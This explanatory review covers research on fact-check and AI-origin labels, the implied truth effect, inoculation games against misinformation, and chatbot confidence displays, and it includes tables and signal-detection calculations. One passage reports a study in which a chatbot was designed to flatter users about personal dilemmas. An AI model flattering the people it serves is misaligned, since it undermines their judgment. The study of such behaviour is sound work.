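| | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
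| All false headlines | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When the only stamp used was "FALSE", people became more willing to share unstamped headlines. The increase was larger for false headlines (6.4 points) than for true ones (3.6 points), so people became slightly worse at choosing which unstamped headlines to share. They still shared fewer false headlines overall, because three quarters of the false headlines were stamped.

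Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, as the model predicts. The stamps also made people less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps, which the model does not predict. Pennycook and colleagues take this as a sign that people consider more than accuracy when they decide what to share. For example, someone might avoid posting an unverified story because friends could think less of her for it.

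That reluctance applied to true headlines as well as false ones. It did little damage in this study, because most of the true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp. If checkers could verify only a few true stories, most true news would be unstamped. Assuming the percentages in the table stayed the same, stamps would reduce the sharing of true news whenever checkers verified less than about half of it.

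After the task, 38.3% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps said that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. They were nearly right, because if Snopes had checked 24 of the 32 headlines and found 12 false, it had verified 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines. Among those who saw both stamps, 16.0% said the same, but they were mistaken because every verified headline had a "TRUE" stamp.

### How many false headlines need a tag?

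In the second study, "FALSE" stamps made people 13.7 points less willing to share a stamped false headline and 6.4 points more willing to share an unstamped one. Let t be the share of false headlines that carry a stamp. If the two effects stay constant, stamps reduce the total sharing of false headlines only when:

13.7 × t > 6.4 × (1 − t)

This works out to t > 32%. If only 10% of false headlines had a stamp, people would be willing to share 34.2% of all false headlines, compared with 29.8% if none had one. The same calculation for belief in the first study gives a threshold of about 26%. Pennycook and colleagues put it at about a third.

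Few false stories are likely to get a tag, since inventing a story takes much less work than debunking it. Tagging is also slow. A leaked Facebook email from 2017 indicated that the company took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, so even stories that eventually get a tag first circulate without one. And fact-checkers usually tag only blatant falsehoods, so a misleading story about a real event would stay untagged and might gain credibility from the tags on outright fabrications.

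The threshold depends on the assumption that a missing tag has the same effect however rare tags are, which Bayes' rule gives a reason to doubt. If checkers examine only 5% of headlines, the probability that an untagged one is true is 51%, up from 50%, so a reader who knows the coverage has almost no reason to change her mind. Tags would lower such a reader's average belief in false headlines at any level of coverage. If checkers examine 20%, her belief in the tagged false headlines drops from 50% to zero and her belief in the untagged false ones rises to 56%, for an average of 44%.

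A reader who always assumes that checkers examine three quarters of headlines would give untagged ones an 80% chance of being true, however many the checkers actually examine. If they examine only a fifth, her average belief in false headlines would rise from 50% to 64%. Tags would lower that average only if the checkers examined more than 37.5% of headlines.

Pennycook and colleagues did not vary coverage within either study, so their results cannot show which reader is more typical. The implied truth effect was larger in the second study, where participants knew that coverage was high. But the stamps in that study were also easier to notice than the tags in the first, and participants answered a question about sharing instead of accuracy.

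There is more evidence about the labeled stories themselves. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants. *Fact checks work*, an article by Reynolds (2024) for the British Psychological Society, reports that labels reduced belief in false headlines by nearly 30% and willingness to share them by nearly 25%. Even among people with no trust in fact-checkers, belief fell by 12.9%. However, a high proportion of the false posts in these experiments carried labels, so the results don't show what happens when few do.

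The threshold also leaves out true headlines, which people shared more often when they had no stamp. Suppose 95 out of 100 unstamped headlines are true. With the effects from the second study, a reader would share 3.4 more true headlines and 0.3 more false ones. A platform mainly concerned about a dangerous false story would not count this as an improvement, but Acerbi and colleagues presumably would, because they argue that accepting reliable news matters more than rejecting the small amount of misinformation people see.

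### Do other experiments find the same effect?

Some other experiments found no significant implied truth effect, but they were too imprecise to rule out one as small as Pennycook and colleagues found for belief. The May 2017 test of "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags left two of its six false headlines untagged. On a four-point scale, people rated these two headlines 0.02 points higher if they had seen "Disputed" tags on the others, and 0.04 points higher if they had seen "Rated false" tags. Neither increase was significant, but both are close to the effect in the first study by Pennycook and colleagues, whose 1.1 points are equivalent to 0.03 on this scale.

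Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested two kinds of label. When they labeled every false headline "False", ratings of the unlabeled true headlines did not change significantly. Labeling headlines as AI-generated did not significantly change ratings of unlabeled headlines in either of two experiments. In the second, those ratings rose by an estimated 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11. That interval includes 0.06 points, which would match the effect in the first Pennycook study, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that large.

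A 2026 experiment on labeled images found that people believed more false claims when the accompanying pictures had no label. The labels marked AI-generated images, not false claims, so the result is related to the implied truth effect but doesn't directly replicate it.

### Alarms and silence

Engineers and psychologists who study alarms have long distinguished how people respond to a warning from how they respond to its absence. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on as normal while it is silent. (This is a narrower meaning than reliance on an AI's advice.) When only some headlines are tagged, compliance means doubting the tagged ones, and reliance means believing the untagged ones because they have no tag. The implied truth effect is an increase in this kind of reliance.

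A warning system can deserve high compliance but low reliance, or the reverse. An oversensitive smoke detector may go off whenever someone makes toast but never miss a fire, so people can safely sleep while it is silent and needn't run outside every time it sounds. Fact-check tags with low coverage call for the opposite response. In the example where error-free checkers examine a fifth of the headlines, a tagged headline is certainly false, but an untagged one still has a 44% chance of being false. The reader should therefore believe every tag but take very little reassurance from the lack of one. Asking her only how much she trusts the tags would not show whether she does both.

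People struggle to match their responses to the quality of warnings. In one laboratory task, students monitored a simulated production process using a warning light. They partly adjusted to how informative the light was, but kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the experiment. These warnings were especially hard to ignore when the light was part of the display the students were judging. Labels on headlines and pictures are also usually part of the display people are judging.

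### Labels that mark origin

Laws in the European Union and China now require labels on some AI-generated content, partly to protect people from misinformation. The labels mark where content came from, and they can appear on both true and false items. A reader who treats the label as a sign of falsehood will reject the true items along with the false ones.

In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Half of the headlines were originals, and half were versions that ChatGPT had written from the same articles. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings of its accuracy and participants' willingness to share it by an average of only 2.66 percentage points, about as much for true headlines as for false ones. Labeling false headlines "False" lowered the same ratings by 9.33 points.

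Without labels, the participants rated ChatGPT's versions as more accurate than the originals, so they did not dislike the AI's writing. A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the US and the UK, suggests that they disliked what they thought the label meant. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished a journalist's text or written a first draft, the label had no significant effect. When they explained that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did without an explanation. People who see the label on its own seem to assume that no journalist was involved.

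The effect on perceived accuracy also appears in a sample chosen to represent the British public. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. Those readers rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale and were less interested in the policy, but they supported the policy as much as the other readers and were no more worried about misinformation in general.

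The label had less effect on people who had just read a short explanation of generative AI, though Wang and colleagues had expected it to have more. Many people knew little about the technology when the survey took place in mid-2024, and perhaps the label seemed less alarming once they learned that news organizations were already using it.

A label that lowers accuracy ratings may not change people's opinions, as in the British study. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly with 1,601 Americans. Participants read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. On average, the arguments raised support for the policy by 9.7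 points on a 100-point scale.

The AI label made almost no difference to that figure, an estimated 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0). It also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it, even though 94.6% of those who saw the label believed it. The word "expert" in the label may have offset some of the distrust that a plain AI label causes. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected any factual errors in the messages, so their study shows only that the label did not weaken accurate arguments. But Spearing and colleagues found that misleading text about trickle-down economics also influenced people, whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

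An origin label may have more effect when people think they are looking at a mixture of human and AI work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed that some profiles were AI-written and others were not. In a conversation with a chatbot, users know that every reply comes from the AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A banner disclosing that it was an AI did not significantly change any perception the researchers measured.

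### What happens to unlabeled images

In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the accompanying claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A study would also need to include true claims and human-made images to show whether such labels help people judge what is true.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. The posts covered all four combinations of a true or false caption with a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, a second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third saw that label applied with some mistakes. Participants said whether they believed each claim.

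| | Change in belief when labels were present |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | Lower |
| True claim, AI image | Lower |
| False claim, human-made image | Higher |
| True claim, human-made image | No significant change |

One would expect this if people took a label as a sign that a claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. As intended, labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but the gain was small. People rejected such claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not.

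Overall, d′ was 0.41 among people who saw labels and 0.47 among those who did not. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046) and so is weak evidence that labels made discernment worse. It is better evidence against the idea that labels would prompt people to think harder about every post, which should have raised d′.

The criterion, c, did not differ significantly between people who saw labels and those who didn't, but an average over all the posts can hide changes in opposite directions. People who saw labels became more skeptical of claims with AI images and less skeptical of false claims with human-made ones.

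The result also depends on the mix of posts. Half of the claims with AI images were true, so the label did not help users tell true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true claims with AI images on fact-checking sites and had to rewrite the captions of false ones. If most realistic AI images in a user's feed accompany false claims, treating the label as a warning would improve the user's judgments. This approach would help less as more people used AI images to illustrate true stories.

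The increased belief in false claims with human-made images is a problem because people can deceive others without AI, for example by putting a misleading caption on an old photograph. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may think the platform labels everything false, or that the labels may draw their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception.

### When the label is wrong

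In the third group, a third of the "AI-Generated" labels were on human-made images, and a third of the AI images had no label. People still followed the labels. They believed more of the claims with AI images, both true and false, than the group that saw only correct labels, as one would expect when some of those images were unlabeled. For human-made images, the two groups did not differ significantly.

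Participants could hardly tell whether the labels were reliable. After the task, 72% of those who had seen faulty labels thought that some AI images had gone unlabeled, but so did 67% of those who had seen only correct ones. Similarly, 53% and 49% thought that some human-made images had been labeled. The questions may have suggested that there were mistakes. Even so, much like people who have read a general warning about a chatbot, participants were suspicious of the labels in general but had little idea whether these particular ones were wrong.

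When Altay and Gilardi wrongly put the AI label on some human-written headlines, ratings of those headlines also fell, by 0.12 to 0.20 points on a six-point scale, depending on which unlabeled headlines they used for comparison. The label lowered ratings of AI-written headlines by about as much, so readers were responding to the label rather than the writing.

### Chatbots that label some of their statements

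Applying these results to chatbots requires inference, because the experiments tested headlines, articles and images, not answers in which only some statements are marked. Pennycook and colleagues expect the implied truth effect wherever nobody can attach a warning to every misleading statement. This condition applies to a chatbot whose interface flags doubtful claims, for instance by highlighting passages in which the model has low confidence.

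Suppose a chatbot makes 100 statements, 80 of them right, and software flags ten of the 20 wrong ones and none of the right ones. Of the 90 unflagged statements, 80 are right, or 89%, so the user should trust them slightly more than the chatbot's statements overall. If she assumes the software catches 19 out of 20 errors, she will think 99% of the unflagged statements are right and may stop checking them. In that case, the flags would help her reject the ten errors they mark but make her more likely to miss the other ten.

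The ten that remain may also be the hardest to notice. Software might catch an invented court case by looking it up but miss a real case that the chatbot has described incorrectly. Similarly, fact-checkers tag fabrications but leave misleading accounts of real events untagged.

Citations resemble the "TRUE" stamp more than the "FALSE" one. Suppose 80 of the chatbot's 100 statements are right, and it cites sources for 50, of which 45 are right. Then 35 of the 50 uncited statements are right, or 70%. A user would have good reason to be more careful with the uncited statements, but going by the second Pennycook study, she might ignore correct ones because they lack a citation.

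A citation means only that the chatbot has attached a source, which may not support the statement, whereas the "TRUE" stamp meant that a fact-checker had found the headline true. People followed AI labels even when a third of the labels were wrong, so some users will probably accept a statement because it has a citation, without opening the source.

An interface could avoid the ambiguity by marking statements differently depending on whether software has confirmed them, found them doubtful, or not checked them. This would copy the arrangement that removed the implied truth effect for headlines. It would work only if the checks were independent of the chatbot and usually right, and if users didn't read "not checked" as "probably wrong". When most statements in an answer are unchecked but correct, that misreading would bring back blanket skepticism.

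## Does training teach discernment or suspicion?

Short training against misinformation often makes people more cautious, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes them more discerning. When discernment improves, the gain is usually small. Most of the evidence comes from studies of inoculation, also called prebunking, which shows people common manipulation techniques before they encounter them in real posts and articles.

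The name "inoculation" comes from an analogy with vaccines. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that seeing weakened arguments against one of their beliefs would help people resist stronger attacks on it later. Newer versions try to protect people from many false claims at once by teaching them to recognize the techniques those claims share, such as fearmongering and quoting fake experts.

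### A game and its usual test

In *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player runs a fake news operation. She chooses which stories to post and tries to gain followers without losing all her credibility, which would end the game. She earns a badge for each of six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarization, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. A similar five-minute game, *Go Viral!*, covers misinformation about COVID-19. Other inoculations are videos that illustrate a technique with made-up, nonpolitical examples.

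To test *Bad News*, researchers usually ask people to rate headlines from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable) before and after playing. Some studies add a control group that plays Tetris. People rate false headlines as less reliable after the game, but blanket skepticism would also lower those ratings. Early papers treated this drop as the main result. One paper left true headlines out of its main analysis, and another collected ratings of them but did not report them.

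### The first reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed the original data. Of 41 candidate papers, five had tested a game, collected ratings of both true and false news, and made the raw data available. For each player, the researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and a measure of caution from −1 (accepting) to 1 (cautious). The table shows the results for people who played a game. Where a study had several later tests, the "after" column gives their average.

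| Game and players | AUC before | AUC after | Rise in caution (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 website visitors | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| *Bad News*, 96 people | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| *Bad News*, 480 people, headline set A | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| *Bad News*, same experiment, set B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 58 people | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.40 |
| *Bad News*, 54 people | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
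| *Go Viral!*, 1,771 website visitors | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 people | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Caution rose significantly in every row except set B. The AUC rose significantly in only three rows, and there are reasons to discount each. The website visitors who played *Bad News* rated only two true headlines, both about widely reported events. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that people already rated these headlines near the top of the scale before they played. General suspicion may barely lower the rating of a story everyone knows is true, while ratings of invented stories have plenty of room to fall.

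The gain was tiny (d = 0.06) for the 1,771 people who played *Go Viral!*. For the 151 people, it appeared only in a follow-up a week later that used new headlines. The Tetris players also improved in that follow-up, probably because the new headlines were easier to judge.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games make people more suspicious without making them more discerning, but the evidence for increased suspicion is stronger than the evidence that discernment doesn't improve. The average AUC rose in seven of the eight rows and stayed level in the other, while in the five control groups it rose twice, fell twice and stayed level once. An experiment with 50 to 100 players would usually miss a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation, so the games could be producing a small gain in discernment alongside a larger rise in caution.

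Measured caution can also rise without people rejecting more true news. Suppose a player accepts 80% of true headlines both before and after the game, but her acceptance of false ones falls from 40% to 30%. Her discernment (d′) rises from 1.1 to 1.4, and her measured caution (c) rises from −0.29 to −0.16 because she accepts fewer headlines overall. The 13,564 website visitors showed roughly this pattern.

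The 58 players in the fifth row came closer to blanket skepticism, because they accepted fewer true headlines as well as fewer false ones. They were still more cautious 13 weeks later. But they had taken the same test of 18 false headlines and three true ones five times, and by the end the Tetris group had become more cautious too. In a similar experiment with only one follow-up, the extra caution was no longer significant after nine weeks.

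### Retests by other researchers

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports four replications that included more true posts than the original study. Playing the game lowered belief in true posts as much, or nearly as much, as in false ones. The game made players more cautious but had little or no effect on their discernment.

Supporters of inoculation have also tried to improve the tests. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023), in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, developed a test in which half the headlines are true, and gave a short version to 421 *Bad News* players. Seabrooke and colleagues list this study among those that found more caution but no better discernment. Two of the test's developers, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, created the game, so the result is hard to attribute to hostile researchers.

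The largest gain in discernment (d = 0.45) came from an experiment with 1,002 people in India. All of them rated one set of headlines before playing the game and a different set afterward, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and reversed the order for about half of them. Discernment (AUC) was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and caution did not change significantly either. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a gain of d = 0.3, but not one of d = 0.1.

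In a study of 516 Swedish students, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91. Seabrooke and colleagues dismiss this gain as negligible because its reported effect size was only 0.06. That figure looks too low, since a smaller rise among the website visitors, from 0.88 to 0.91, had an effect size of 0.17. But the Swedish study had no control group, so something other than the game could have caused the improvement.

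### Two larger analyses

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, after analyzing 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more skeptical or more credulous in general. They estimated the effects across all the experiments together, which makes small gains easier to detect.

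*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* covers a wider range of training. It is a network meta-analysis, which can compare several treatments even if no single experiment tested them all. Across 30 experiments with 30,530 people, inoculation, media literacy training, and an exercise in which people wrote letters to their elders made people stricter but no more discerning. Reminders to think about accuracy changed neither discernment nor how strict people were. Paying people for good judgments improved discernment without changing how strict they were.

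### Why the analyses disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from which studies each team included. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham analyzed only games, while Simchon and colleagues added videos. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all 33 experiments came from the research group that promotes inoculation, so a flaw in its usual methods could affect them all. But the data that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed came from the same group, so differences between laboratories alone don't explain the disagreement.

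The network meta-analysis searched the literature more widely but had less evidence about inoculation. According to the supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions*, only 729 people in the main analysis had received inoculation alone, and 2,711 in an extended analysis. The meta-analysis could therefore have missed a gain that Simchon and colleagues detected.

The choice of headlines matters too. Simchon and colleagues describe the skill as telling credible content from manipulative content. This differs slightly from telling true from false, since a reputable newspaper may use polarizing language and a false report may be calm. If only the false headlines in a test use the techniques the game teaches, players can improve their scores by spotting those techniques but may do no better with ordinary news. Stafford raises a similar worry about false headlines with unrealistically clear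 signs of being false. Researchers could check whether players are only spotting techniques by adding true headlines that use them.

Inoculation can also have a narrow effect. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports an exploratory analysis in which one version of the inoculation helped people judge false statements that favored delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11). It did not clearly help with true statements, or with false statements that favored action. An average over all four kinds of statement (true and false, for delay and for action) would hide this difference.

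Comparison groups also differ. Without a control group, researchers may credit the game with changes caused by practice or by different headlines. Tetris is an imperfect control because it exposes people to no misinformation. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest a control game with the same material and playful elements but no training in spotting fake news.

The difference in statistical methods is the easiest to check, because the opposing teams have published their data and code. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested each experiment separately, so they could have missed a small gain that appears when the experiments are combined. The network meta-analysis converted ratings into true-or-false judgments. On scales with a midpoint, such as the seven-point scale in most *Bad News* studies, it treated midpoint ratings as missing and excluded participants with missing values. The overall loss was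 28%. Excluding people who often felt unsure could have changed the estimates of both discernment and caution, and analyzing the full ratings would show by how much.

Combining experiments cannot easily explain the disagreement about caution, though. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found increases in caution that were detectable even in groups of fewer than 100 people, whereas Simchon and colleagues found none overall. The videos, the newer headlines or the way each team measured bias might explain the difference. Applying both measures to the same experiments would show whether the choice of measure is responsible.

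Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Van der Linden co-wrote the favorable analysis and helped create *Bad News*, while Higham's group has argued for ROC analysis and promotes a different kind of training. Simchon and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did not. No reanalysis can remove these interests, but experiments by researchers with no stake in either method would help.

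On current evidence, games like *Bad News* probably improve discernment slightly at best. The evidence of increased suspicion is stronger for the games than for the videos.

### Practice, feedback and pay

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why *Bad News* might not help much. It spends little time on how to recognize true news, and reputable outlets sometimes use the techniques it teaches. It also teaches explicit rules, although people can often tell true headlines from false ones when they say they are guessing or using intuition. Practice on many examples, with feedback after each, may develop that kind of judgment better than a list of techniques. In related work, such practice made people markedly better at telling real images from AI-generated ones.

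Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024), in *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, added feedback exercises to the game *Bad News*. Seabrooke and colleagues list the results of one of these experiments, with 2,558 people. Discernment rose by 0.06 standard deviations among people who did the exercises after the game. Among those who only played, it changed by −0.05, which was not significant. Caution rose by 0.16 with the exercises and 0.35 without them. Feedback seems to have helped, though the gain in discernment was very small. The network meta-analysis found no benefit from feedback alone, but only 57 people had received it.

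The result for financial incentives comes from 1,246 people. A payment doesn't teach anyone how to judge a headline, so at least some participants must have been able to do better than they usually did. They may have thought harder, looked things up, or stopped favoring claims that suited their politics. Each of these would call for a different remedy, and most news readers and chatbot users will never be paid for each correct judgment. But if effort was the reason, people may be more discerning when a mistake would hurt them than they are in an unpaid quiz.

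Studies of media literacy training also conflict. *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 people, reports more favorable results than the network meta-analysis. Maertens and colleagues describe one media literacy program that both increased general distrust and improved discernment.

### A playbook of persuasion

Guo and colleagues tried to choose the techniques more systematically in their "playbook" study, published in October 2026. They used an AI model to identify persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the strategies into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. People who received the fullest briefing learned how common each group was and which groups tended to occur together, then practiced on three claims with feedback.

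Each of the 749 participants then rated seven true claims and 13 false ones on the seven-point scale. The gap between average ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than with no briefing (d = 0.15, p = 0.39). The gap was 0.42 points wider for claims on unfamiliar topics (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80), but only 0.04 points wider for claims on familiar topics.

The AUC results were a little better. The chance that a participant would rate a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%. The increase was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the test did not correct for multiple comparisons. The AUC measures discernment better than the gap in average ratings does, so the result is worth testing again. But only 85% of people finished the briefings on persuasion strategies, compared with 92% for the others, and those who finished may have been more motivated.

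Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate 280 claims as each of 50 simulated US adults. The full briefing widened the gap in these ratings by 1.29 points, more than five times the average effect on real people.

The simulation illustrates how teaching manipulation techniques could backfire. When Gemini 2.5 Flash learned the techniques without a reminder that persuasive claims can be true, its ratings of true claims fell and its gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 points. Guo and colleagues did not detect this problem in people.

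### Learning from conversations with an AI

A person might also learn to judge news by discussing it with a chatbot. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

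Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate after talking with the chatbot, but the improvement did not carry over to new items. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from participants accepting more fake items. They accepted about as many real ones as before, which in signal detection terms means less discernment and, if anything, less suspicion.

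This is good evidence that the conversations did not teach a lasting skill, but weaker evidence that they damaged one. No group went through the same sessions without the chatbot, and tiredness after several long conversations could have lowered the later scores. When participants judged items at the start of a session, before talking to the chatbot, their accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that was not significant.

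How the chatbot taught may matter. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fake items before the conversation (a correlation of 0.46), and those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse (−0.31). Rani and colleagues suggest that questions may encourage learning. But participants who were already better at spotting fakes may have prompted different conversations, and the researchers examined many strategies, so some correlations could be due to chance.

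The experiment also gave participants little reason to doubt the chatbot. Before it began, the researchers removed the six of 55 news items that their system had misjudged. Participants who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, which was sensible because the assistant was so accurate. The study cannot show whether they would have resisted a wrong answer argued just as persuasively.

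### What a lesson about AI would need to teach

Training based on *Bad News* may not help much with a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. A chatbot usually describes an invented court case in neutral prose, without appealing to fear or attacking an opponent, so a user who knows those techniques will see nothing wrong. An AI-literacy lesson would have to teach signs that distinguish the system's wrong answers from its right ones, or teach people how to check. Practice with feedback could help if the examples included plenty of correct answers, some of which sound unlikely.

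A trial of such a lesson should report separately how often people accept correct and wrong suggestions. It should also test people again weeks later, on new questions and without the teaching materials, because they may do well right after a lesson without having learned a lasting skill.

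## Do confidence displays help users pick out wrong answers?

Confidence displays can help users pick out wrong answers if the AI is usually less confident when it is wrong and users give that confidence about the right weight. When researchers designed the confidence scores themselves, informative scores clearly improved people's decisions. Displays of a language model's own uncertainty have had mixed results.

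An interface can show confidence as a percentage, in words such as "highly confident", or by highlighting uncertain passages. Unlike a fixed notice, a confidence display can vary from answer to answer, so it could help users tell right answers from wrong ones even if they don't check any.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

A chatbot that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated. The user can see the odds of error from that number, which can help her decide how much confidence to require before relying on an answer. But she can't use it to pick out the 10% of answers that are wrong, because the chatbot reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

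Confidence displays help users pick out wrong answers only if the chatbot has metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, but reports 98% confidence in half of its answers and 82% in the other half, and both figures are accurate. Of 100 answers, one of the 50 high-confidence ones is wrong, as are nine of the 50 low-confidence ones. A user who checks only the low-confidence half therefore checks nine of the ten wrong answers.

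An AI can also have high sensitivity and poor calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI that reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. A user who took these numbers at face value would accept every answer, while one who knew the pattern would reject all the wrong ones.

Researchers often measure sensitivity with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for the chatbot that always reports 90%, 0.72 for the one that reports 98% or 82%, and 1 for the one that reports 100% or 99%. If confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the AUC converts to a d′ for the display:

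d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

Developers can often correct poor calibration afterward by rescaling the scores (Li and Steyvers, 2025, *Beyond Accuracy*). Rescaling doesn't change which answers have the higher scores, so it can't improve sensitivity. Improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

### How much a useful cue can add

A user who has some discernment of her own can combine it with the display. If the two sources of evidence are independent and she combines them in the best possible way, her d′ becomes:

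d′ combined = √(d′ user² + d′ display²)

The user does this by weighting her own impression and the confidence score by their d′ values, then adding them. The table shows the result for a user whose own d′ is 1.

| d′ of the display | Best combined d′ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.24 |

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, this user accepted 757 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If she had a display whose d′ was also 1 and were just as cautious, she would accept 798 right answers and 42 wrong ones.

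The formula gives an upper limit. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) credits it to Pollack and Madans and lists two of its conditions: both sources keep their full, graded information, and the person uses the best decision rule. An interface that reduces a confidence score to a yes-or-no flag discards some of that information. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calculates that a person with a d′ of 1 and a binary aid with a d′ of 2 can together reach at most about 2.06, instead of the 2.24 the formula gives.

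The reader's impression and the confidence score must also be independent among right answers and among wrong ones. This is doubtful for chatbots, because a false claim that resembles many true ones may both sound plausible to the reader and get a high confidence score. If each source has a d′ of 1 and their correlation is 0.5 within each group, the best combined d′ is 1.15, compared with 1.41 if they were independent.

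The user also needs to know how much weight the display deserves, because an uninformative confidence score can make her less discerning. If her own impression has a d′ of 1 and the display has a d′ of 0, her d′ stays at 1 when she ignores the display but falls to 0.71 when she weights the two equally.

People using automated aids often perform below the statistical ideal, as Bartlett and McCarley note in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, which studied people using an aid that was right 93% of the time. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's ability to tell signal from noise, but an aid that was right 60% of the time did not. People came close to the ideal with the 60% aid because they correctly gave it little weight. They fell furthest short with the most accurate aids because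 they gave them too little weight.

### When a less accurate AI leads to better decisions

Suppose a person is right 57% of the time on her own and can consult one of two AIs. The first is right 66% of the time, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. Her best strategy is to follow it every time, which makes her right 66% of the time. The second is right only 55% of the time, but its confidence perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. She can follow it in the 55 cases out of 100 where it is confident and use her own judgment in the other 45, which makes her right about 81% of the time.

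Li and Steyvers tested a similar comparison with 110 people. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched colored dots move for three seconds and judged which of four colors was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, could revise their own answer, and learned which color was correct. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs.

| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
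|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

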